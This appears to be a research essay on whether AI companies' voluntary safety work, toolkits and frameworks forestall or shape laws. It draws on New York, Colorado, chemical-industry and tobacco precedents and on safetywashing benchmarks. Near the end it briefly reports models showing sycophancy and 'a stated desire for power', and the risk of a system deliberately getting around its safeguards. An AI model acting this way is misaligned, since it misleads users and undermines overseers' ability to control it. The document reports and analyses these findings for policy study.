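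The metric's history complicates the claim. Wong and colleagues report that one of their 27 toolkits, Audit-AI, cites the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection and follows the Commission's practice in choosing its measures of bias, so in this case regulation shaped the toolkit. New York could have taken its ratio from the same federal sources without help from technology companies, and it left out the 0.8 threshold that gives the ratio some force.

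### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's first law, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), was more ambitious. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that met certain requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. For companies using the systems, these requirements included an impact assessment and a yearly review for discrimination.

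The act also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk and took steps to find and correct violations. This gave legal weight to the kind of internal process that toolkits support, but the defence required companies to correct what they found, which New York's law does not.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it came into force, the National Law Review reported. The legislature postponed it to June 2026. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that will apply from January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*,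 2026).

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or lease. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted for less than half of one extra full-time post.

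Existing laws against discrimination remain in force, and a company can't defend itself against a claim under them by showing that it complied with the new act. It also can't comply with the new act just by running a toolkit, because measuring disparities doesn't inform applicants or provide human review. Colorado's revision removed the assessments for which a toolkit would have been most useful, which is the opposite of what one would expect if toolkits had been pushing legislation towards metrics.

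The reported reasons for the change have little to do with toolkits. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions fears of overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state AI laws, and Europe's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive".

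The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters of the replacement at a Senate hearing, so it was not simply a victory for industry over its critics. Consumer Reports, several labour groups and the state's Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. Some supporters may have preferred a weak law to a stronger one that a court had just blocked.

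### What practitioners say companies reward

People who work on responsible AI inside companies offer a less political explanation for the popularity of metrics. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to take the work seriously. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press. Several kept examples of other companies' public failures to show managers. Regulation and customers' demands were also among the most powerful motives.

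One participant said that bias testing and privacy assessments get "great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on workers are "murkier". Wang and colleagues also cite Ali and others, who found that product launches override ethical concerns, that ethics is hard to quantify, and that teams lose what they have learned in frequent reorganisations. So an employee who can report a number has an advantage over one who is worried about labour conditions. Managers could favour toolkits for this reason without thinking about legislation.

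The interviews only partly support a common assumption among critics of ethics washing, that companies gain from displaying their ethics work. Companies responded to failures that outsiders could see, which favours work on visible problems over hidden ones. But good press was rarely a strong motive, and one participant's employer kept its responsible-AI work quiet for fear that journalists would criticise it.

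Measuring bias can also be risky. Another participant pointed out that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing internal material. Wright and colleagues see a similar problem in New York, where an employer that publishes a poor audit may face a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines. That employer would be safer never measuring bias, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the metric protects it.

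Wang and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks and social media, so the participants were probably unusually committed to the work. They saw the prospect of regulation as helping them get resources. If that is typical, weaker laws would give companies less reason to use the toolkits they publish.

### How far the charge is established

There is good evidence that toolkits reduce ethics to technical work, but not that they prevented laws. New York and Colorado both passed laws when toolkits were plentiful, and the recorded reasons for Colorado's retreat do not include toolkits. Anyone who thinks toolkits prevented laws elsewhere would need to name a bill and a legislator whom the toolkits persuaded.

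The claim that toolkits shaped law is more plausible, and it would matter beyond hiring, since a safety benchmark could shape a law on frontier models in the same way. New York did enact a duty that consists largely of reporting a metric. Tracing that duty to toolkits would require drafts, letters or testimony in which companies offered their fairness tools as a model for the law or as a reason to require nothing more. The comments that Groves and others analysed are the right kind of record, and the reported influence was on which tools and which groups of people the law would cover.

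## How can voluntary action forestall a law?

Neither New York nor Colorado is a clear case of companies holding off a law by acting first. Economists have worked out how companies could do it, mostly by thinking about pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats politics as something like a market that consumers must spend resources to enter. Companies can deter them by voluntarily restraining themselves.

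### The model

The companies first decide how much to do voluntarily, such as how far to cut their emissions, knowing how the public is likely to respond. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, because people have to learn about the issue, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the legislature passes a law and the companies must comply with it. Otherwise, there is no law and the voluntary measures stay in place.

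Citizens will campaign for a law only if its benefit to them, beyond what the companies already do, exceeds the cost of campaigning. The companies can anticipate this, so we predict that they will do just enough to make a campaign not worth its cost, as long as that costs them less than the law would.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 40, for a net gain of 60. If the companies' voluntary measures are worth 50 to citizens, citizens still campaign. If the measures are worth 60, citizens gain nothing more by campaigning, so they stop. If the law would have cost the companies 80 and the voluntary measures cost them 45, the companies save 35 by acting first.

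The public ends up with 60 either way. Companies usually try to keep competitors out of a market by making entry less profitable, but here they keep citizens out of politics by making them better off. As long as citizens can see what the measures are worth, forestalling a law can't leave them worse off, because they could always have campaigned instead.

But citizens may misjudge the measures. If the measures appear to be worth 60 but deliver 20, citizens still stop campaigning, and the public ends up 40 worse off than with the law, even after subtracting the cost of the campaign from the law's value. Companies probably also pay less for measures that deliver less, so they have a reason to spend money on making the measures look better than they are. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on voluntary programmes suggest that citizens do stand down, though whether they are right to do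 so depends on the programme.

### When forestalling serves the public

Campaigns often fail, which makes voluntary measures more attractive. If the companies have done nothing and the campaign in the example has an even chance of success, it is worth only 10 to the public on average (half of 100, minus 40).

If the companies have already installed equipment worth 20 to the public, and would keep running it even if a campaign failed, a campaign would lead to either 100 or 20, which averages 60. After the campaign's cost of 40, citizens would be left with 20 on average. They already have that much, so they have no reason to campaign. The public is 10 better off than if the companies had done nothing, whereas the same measures left it worse off when they replaced a law that was certain to pass.

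In general, citizens campaign when *p* × (*L* − *V*) is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the value of the law, *V* is the value of the voluntary measures and *C* is the cost of the campaign.

This result depends on the companies keeping the measures if the campaign fails. If they would withdraw the measures as soon as a campaign began, citizens could expect only 10 from campaigning. The companies could then prevent a campaign with measures worth 10, and the public would gain nothing from the companies moving first. Equipment that is expensive to remove is therefore better for the public than a promise the company can take back. A company that only wants to avoid a law should prefer the promise for the same reason.

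A voluntary programme can also exist because a law has already failed. Under some voluntary agreements, governments offer technical help and good publicity to companies that meet environmental goals. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks environmental taxes. In that case the agreement would not have forestalled the tax. Earlier economists had treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation.

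Companies have other reasons to act voluntarily. Innes and Sam (2008) mention avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections, as well as encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. This last motive is the one behind the charge of entrenchment. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that cutting pollution may also save money. So we can't infer from a voluntary programme alone that a company wanted to avoid a law.

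### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered for the faults of the others.

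The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check it. As of the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

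King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the Environmental Protection Agency, for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

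King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. They are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement.

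Non-members, by contrast, improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, the programme had some benefit, though not the one the association advertised. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade.

The study has some limits. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier, and they may have improved in ways the emissions data don't capture, such as worker safety. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a new management system had since replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification.

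Responsible Care is good evidence that a prominent programme can have no measurable benefit among its members, so the gap between 60 and 20 in the forestalling model's example is realistic. King and Lenox attribute the gap to the companies' shared reputation. Unlike overfishing, which depletes the fish a community depends on, pollution by a chemical company mainly damages the industry's reputation, and a trade association can repair that by changing perceptions without reducing pollution.

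There is less evidence that the programme prevented a law, since King and Lenox measured emissions, not legislation. In the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, Basta mentions the view that the industry was trying to "head off an avalanche of regulation", but attributes it only to "some". To show that the industry succeeded, one would have to identify a law that would probably have passed without the programme.

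King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body that Joseph Rees had judged, in an earlier study, to be highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Because the institute relied on a regulator, its success offers little support to a company that proposes voluntary action instead of a regulator.

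### Tobacco-funded research

Responsible Care concerned what companies did in their factories. The tobacco industry's main voluntary effort was funding science, which makes it a closer comparison for safety research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) summarises what historians and health researchers have found about this funding.

In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer and demand for cigarettes fell, the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those responsible for public health, and set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

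Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They looked for work that might let them blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets.

The companies then used the research to defend themselves. At a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. Philip Morris also looked for European scientists with no previous connection to the industry who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. This search became part of an operation called the Whitecoat Project.

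Tobacco companies' motives for funding research, and the uses they made of it, are much better documented than any AI company's, because litigation forced the tobacco industry to hand over its internal papers. Abdalla and Abdalla don't estimate how long the research delayed any law. Hiltner (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, agrees that industry-sponsored research has tended to favour tobacco, but this finding concerns scholarship rather than legislation.

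Tobacco companies looked responsible when they displayed their grants to universities, which raised the apparent value of their voluntary action. They also used research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, which lowered the apparent value of a law. If citizens think a law is worth 50 instead of 100, and the campaign still costs 40, voluntary measures worth only 10 will stop them from campaigning. OpenAI warned of catastrophe when it announced its Superalignment team. Research presented with such warnings should make a law look more valuable, so the comparison with tobacco fits badly in this respect.

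### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla, then at the University of Toronto and Harvard Medical School, named their study after the Whitecoat Project. They asked whether large technology companies' funding of universities could serve the same purposes as tobacco funding had, such as improving the companies' image, influencing which questions scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics.

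They searched the public websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from one of the companies at some point. Of the 33 who had published a paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58%) had received such funding, and the number rose to 32 when graduate funding and past employment, including internships, were counted. They also found 17 position papers on the social impact of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 of which had an author with a past or present financial tie.

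The brothers conclude that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which overstates their result. They counted professors who had received even a single grant many years ago, and they could not establish the funding of another 16 professors who worked on ethics. The companies also seem to have funded ethics researchers at the same rate as other AI researchers, rather than targeting them. Of the 83 professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 had received direct funding, which is also 58%.

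A professor who needs grants may choose questions that a funder will like, even if nobody intends to influence the research. Abdalla and Abdalla base their argument on this pressure and don't claim that the companies set out to manipulate academia. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Mohamed Abdalla said that the work was not meant to question researchers' integrity. He added that he could not assume he had escaped influence himself, since he had interned at Google.

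The comparison with tobacco has attracted more criticism than the counts. Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to the New Statesman. The brothers call the analogy "polarizing and imperfect", and accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. It is also easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm harmed democracy. The brothers say they chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because computer scientists had been reluctant to believe that funding could affect their work. This may get readers' attention, but disgust at tobacco companies is not evidence about Google. Academics also often need a company's permission to study its systems, so refusing all contact would rule out some of the most useful research.

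Google has used the same reasoning as its critics. When the Campaign for Accountability published a report on Google's funding of academics, the company questioned the report because Oracle, which stood to gain from damaging Google, had funded the group.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) analysed 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Of these, 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' disclosure rules covered, and fewer than half of those articles disclosed it. The ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Companies would produce this pattern if they preferred to support research on users' choices over research on their own products. But Bak-Coleman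 and colleagues say they can't definitively show that funding redirected anyone's attention, and the companies may have found some topics easier to collaborate on.

Articles with industry ties also received about twice as much attention on average, including more references in policy documents. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) report a similar citation advantage for industry-funded AI research. Legislators are therefore more likely to come across industry-linked work, whether because of its funding, quality or access to data.

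### What the model predicts

If companies act voluntarily in order to avoid a law, they should do more when a law is likely and less when it isn't. In the example, companies need voluntary measures worth 60 to prevent a campaign that is certain to succeed. If the chance of success is 80%, they need measures worth 50, and at 50% they need only 20. At 40%, a campaign has no net benefit even if the companies do nothing, so they don't need any measures. These figures assume that companies keep their measures if a campaign fails. If they would withdraw them, they need to offer even less when the chance of success is between 40% and 100%.

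Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the prediction in American data on toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. The measure is imperfect because membership may also reflect the views of customers and employees, who can pressure a company without any law. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In AI, the staff Wang and colleagues interviewed said that the prospect of regulation helped them get resources, which is consistent with the model.

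When the threat of a law passes, companies won't always cut back their voluntary efforts as readily as they expanded them. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, and an AI company can't withdraw a safety method that it has already published. But the AI company can easily reassign its researchers or rewrite its safety framework, so a test that infers a company's motives from the timing of its efforts should look mainly at commitments that are easy to reverse.

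## By what routes could alignment research weaken or strengthen the case for rules?

Alignment research can affect every part of the calculation citizens make in the forestalling model. It can weaken the case for a law by making voluntary effort look more valuable or a law look premature. If only the companies understand the research, outsiders will also find it harder to draft a good law. But the research can also strengthen the case for a law, by showing that a danger is real or by providing a test that the law could require.

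Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a general version of the charge. They borrow a distinction from Tim Wu, a legal scholar who wrote about file-sharing software in 2003. A developer can avoid a law by designing a product that falls outside it, or can try to change the law. Wu thought developers would pursue change mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also change the law through technology, including safety evaluations and alignment techniques. They worry that these techniques direct regulators' attention towards voluntary standards that the industry controls, though they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people.

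### "The problem is technical and we are solving it"

If the danger from AI is that models may not do what their developers intend, the remedy is a better way of training or supervising models, and the developers are well placed to find it. A legislator who accepts this may conclude that a law would add little.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed the content of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and how their language presented each company. They found the documents by searching for words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety". The companies offered technical safeguards and internal committees as evidence of responsibility. They described that responsibility as shared with users, governments and civil society, and left unclear who would answer for actual harm.

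Google calls self-regulation and co-regulation "the most effective practical way" to handle the great majority of AI problems, though it also says that it would be "undemocratic" to let companies alone set standards for uses of AI that could transform society. OpenAI maintains that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". By this reasoning, a company has to build more powerful models to make them safe.

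The study by De and colleagues is a close reading and doesn't measure how often the companies made each argument or whether any legislator believed it. Wilfley and colleagues counted words and found that OpenAI's language also varied with its audience. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 17.2% of the company's research publications but only 3.8% of its web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI, so academic partners may have encouraged its use. Word counts can also mislead. For example, "policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, but mainly in the technical sense of a rule by which an AI system chooses its actions.

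Critics object that technical language obscures questions about who is harmed and who is liable. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that such language can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". Yew and Judge add that companies present alignment as automatic, which hides the human labour behind it and makes it harder to decide who is responsible when a model causes harm.

The argument from technical progress is partly right, because a statute can't make a model honest if nobody knows how to. But it can still require developers to report failures or to delay a release until a method works. Even a complete solution protects the public only from the developers that use it. If one company invents a reliable way to detect deception and a competitor finds it too expensive, the research has made a binding rule more useful, because the rule can now require a method that works.

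In the documents De and colleagues studied, all three companies describe some role for government, and Anthropic urges governments to act promptly on AI policy.

### "The science is too immature to write into law"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in response to SB 1047 in 2024 that the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge, who quote him, found the same argument in a 2023 submission in which OpenAI suggested that governments concentrate on maturing the "nascent" practice of evaluating AI risks and capabilities. Google made a related argument in one of the documents that De and colleagues examined, saying it wanted changes to general liability rules "only after thorough research establishing the failure" of existing law.

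Yew and Judge cite Stephen Casper and others (2025), who compare calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with the "deny and delay" tactics of earlier debates over tobacco and climate change. The comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies disputed findings that outsiders had already made, whereas AI companies often say that the evidence doesn't exist yet, and publish some of the evidence that does. The comparison is more persuasive when the missing evidence is in a company's own records, because a company that asks for more evidence before any law is passed can then also determine how long that takes.

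The three requests would also lead to different outcomes. The public funding for better evaluations that OpenAI suggested could bring a well-designed law closer. Google's condition is harder to meet, because the clearest proof that liability law has failed would be injured people who could not get compensation.

Companies can reasonably reply that immature measures make bad law. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, uses an unreliable median test. A legislature that wrote a poor safety benchmark into a statute could give developers a reason to optimise the wrong thing, and might take years to correct the mistake.

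The immaturity of safety tests is a reason to avoid prescribing a particular test, and Amodei's objection was to legislating "too prescriptively". It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to disclose which tests they ran and what they found. A law can do that without specifying the tests, and regulators would learn from the disclosures which tests work.

OpenAI says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned" before releasing it. But if evaluations are too unreliable for a legislature to use, they are also a weak basis for a developer to decide that a model is safe to release. A company could answer that it combines several imperfect tests with its own judgement, and that a statute can't do this. That may be true, but then the public is relying more on the company's judgement than on the science.

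### Companies have the expertise and the models

Legislators need to understand frontier models to write laws on them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise "their own ignorance" look for expertise, but the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". The paper treats this as a reason for caution about regulating in haste, since a regulator that depends on companies may end up serving them. This could equally be a reason to give public bodies their own expertise.

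Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about which policy outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how industry might bring them about. They define capture as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare, but accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. The interviews help identify how influence might work, but 17 experts' opinions can't establish how often it succeeds.

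The evidence about who produces the research is better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations.

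The universities published more papers on generative AI than the companies did (3,578 to 1,527), but the companies' papers received more citations (119,845 to 78,858). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for papers on safety and reliability than any of the universities did.

The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. After adjusting for authorship, they produced 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. Neither group published anything on how chatbots might encourage addiction or emotional relationships, although families had already sued Character.AI over its bots. If legislators learn which problems matter from the best-known research, they may overlook these subjects.

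Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a concern with existential risk that spread from companies to universities. The universities' figure for high-stakes subjects was only 6%, so corporate interests can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed relevant papers that used other terms.

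Access to data is probably a bigger problem than the choice of topics. Companies have usage logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. Outside researchers must rely on published incidents and limited collections of chats, and academic partnerships typically require the company's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues call this secrecy an "economically rational response" to competition and the risk of lawsuits. It leaves legislators with few ways to check what companies tell them, even if the companies have no plan to deceive them.

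In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research and testing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* presents the agreements as a sign that the government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with" industry experts. It contrasts them with the technology industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047 around the same time.

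The contrast is fair, but the agreements are weak evidence of dependence. They concerned testing, and a public body that can test models itself relies less on companies' claims. Its independence depends largely on whether it can publish bad results and whether a company can end its access for doing so. Legislators can also hear from company insiders. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including one on insiders' perspectives.

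### Safety measures that track general capability

The word "safetywashing", like "ethics washing", is modelled on "greenwashing". Writers worried about the dangers of advanced AI applied it to companies that exaggerate how safe their products are or how much they care about safety. A company can do this by setting up a safety team, publicising it in the media and giving it little power.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the term a narrower, measurable meaning. More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, including many tests that researchers call safety benchmarks. A company can therefore train a larger model, report a higher safety score and present a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

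To find out which benchmarks allow this, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination served as each model's capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which would be 100% if they were identical and −100% if they were opposite. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

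| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
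| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

The tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more closely with capability than the capability tests did with each other on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were open to safetywashing.

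Their example of calibration shows how a measure can go wrong. When a well-calibrated model claims to be 70% confident, it is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which adds calibration error to a quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A company could therefore improve its Brier score with a more accurate model that was no better at judging its own confidence. In chat models, the researchers found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% when they measured calibration error alone.

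Ren and colleagues also give an example from a company. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, contains ambiguous questions that test for prejudice and clear ones that serve as a comparison. Performance on the clear questions has a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. This could have been an honest mistake. The researchers say that companies safetywash more under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny, but they compared benchmarks and did not track how companies' reporting changed when a law was likely.

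A safety score that correlates highly with capability is poor evidence of any safety work beyond making the model more capable. The property it measures can still be worth having, because a model that avoids medical misconceptions, for example, is safer to consult however its developer achieved this.

Ren and colleagues measured "alignment" with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test whether people prefer a model's answers. They left out areas without established benchmarks, including research on making models' internal workings transparent. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether a method for catching a deceptive model would be safetywashing.

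The models in the study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now old, and the researchers recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods changed. Later work has broadened the complaint from individual benchmarks to companies' choice of research. Strauss and colleagues argue that alignment research overlooked side effects such as sycophancy. In the earlier study, sycophancy was among the problems that got worse as models became more capable, so a company could not have made it look better by training a larger model.

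A law requiring each new model to beat its predecessor on TruthfulQA might do little to change developers' behavior, since they could usually comply by doing what they had already planned. If the law set a minimum score on the biosecurity test, compliance would become harder with each more capable model, and developers would have to remove the hazardous knowledge or prevent the model from revealing it.

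### Company frameworks as the template for law

Research supplies the tests and safeguards in a company's safety framework, and the company chooses the thresholds. A legislature looking for a workable rule may adopt the result, as California did in SB 53. The European Union also asks developers for a framework in its Code of Practice.

Yew and Judge argue that voluntary commitments by companies establish the companies as the technical authorities and make self-governance look legitimate. Companies are open about wanting to shape regulation. Anthropic wants rules to be "as surgical as possible" and fears that burdensome ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI says that independent evaluations can inform "new standards and laws".

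A law that copies a company's framework can still benefit the public. Suppose a framework is worth 50 to the public if the company follows it, but there is an even chance that the company will abandon it, so its expected value is 25. A fully enforced law requiring the same measures would be worth 50, even though the company would have to do nothing new. But if the legislature would otherwise have passed a stricter law worth 100, copying the framework leaves the public 50 worse off. Whether the copying counts as capture depends largely on what the legislature would have done instead, which nobody can observe.

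In other industries, the engineers who build a new machine usually understand its faults first, so it makes sense for regulators to start from their practices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. It adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, but concedes that large firms have often exploited existing rules. This is some evidence against the charge that companies seek rules to entrench themselves, but a company can weaken a rule without wanting to exclude anyone.

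Some critics see more deliberate interference. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed news coverage of major AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a good source of examples, but they overrepresent conflict and can't show how often ordinary technical advice improved a rule.

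Anthropic itself compares AI evaluations with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The comparison supports stronger rules than a company framework provides. Strauss and colleagues point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and car manufacturing have independent testing and mandatory disclosure, which AI lacks. Manufacturers in those industries contribute expertise, but others can check their results.

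Copying a company's framework into law seems to be ordinary standard-setting if public officials can examine the evidence for it, consult people outside the company and raise the requirements later. It is closer to capture if the company keeps control of the thresholds and alone judges whether it has met them. SB 53 is a mixed case because it enforces thresholds that developers choose themselves.

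### Research that gives legislators grounds to act

The biosecurity result in the study by Ren and colleagues is also an argument for regulation. They found similar correlations for hazardous knowledge of chemistry (−81.1%) and cybersecurity (−86.0%). More capable models were more dangerous on these tests, so legislators can't expect ordinary technical progress to remove the problem. The tests measure knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon, but they show that greater capability doesn't improve every kind of safety.

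Companies have also published unwelcome findings about their own models. Anthropic has reported models showing sycophancy and "a stated desire for power". Google has described the risk that a system could recognise a conflict with its instructions and deliberately get around its safeguards. According to Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic also documented people using its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots.

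A company that wanted only to reassure legislators would have little reason to publish warnings about its own models. Critics answer that such warnings can serve a company's interests by making it look indispensable or by drawing attention away from more immediate harms. Both effects are possible, but legislators can also use published findings in ways the company didn't intend. If a developer reports that its model helps criminals write malware, a legislative committee can cite the report to argue that developers should be required to monitor misuse.

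Evidence of what AI models can do seems to have changed the Trump administration's attitude to safety. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used to justify "censorship and regulations", and promised that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. Less than a year later, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the same body would handle government reviews of AI models. By then the National Security Agency was using a model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Platformer judged that the administration had gone from dismissing safety concerns to "a mild panic".

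This is the opposite of deflection, since officials who had rejected safety standards turned to testing when they saw what a model could do. It is only a partial example of research leading to law, because the reviews came from the executive branch, not a statute. It also shows why an evaluation body may matter even when the government in power has little interest in it. The renamed center could take on the reviews without Congress first creating a new agency.

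Alignment research could also make binding rules easier to write. Ren and colleagues took their definitions of dangerous capabilities from a federal executive action and state legislation, then looked for benchmarks that measured them. A legislature could instead start with a benchmark and require developers to report their results. The benchmark would have to be one that outsiders can repeat and that a developer can't pass just by making the model more capable.

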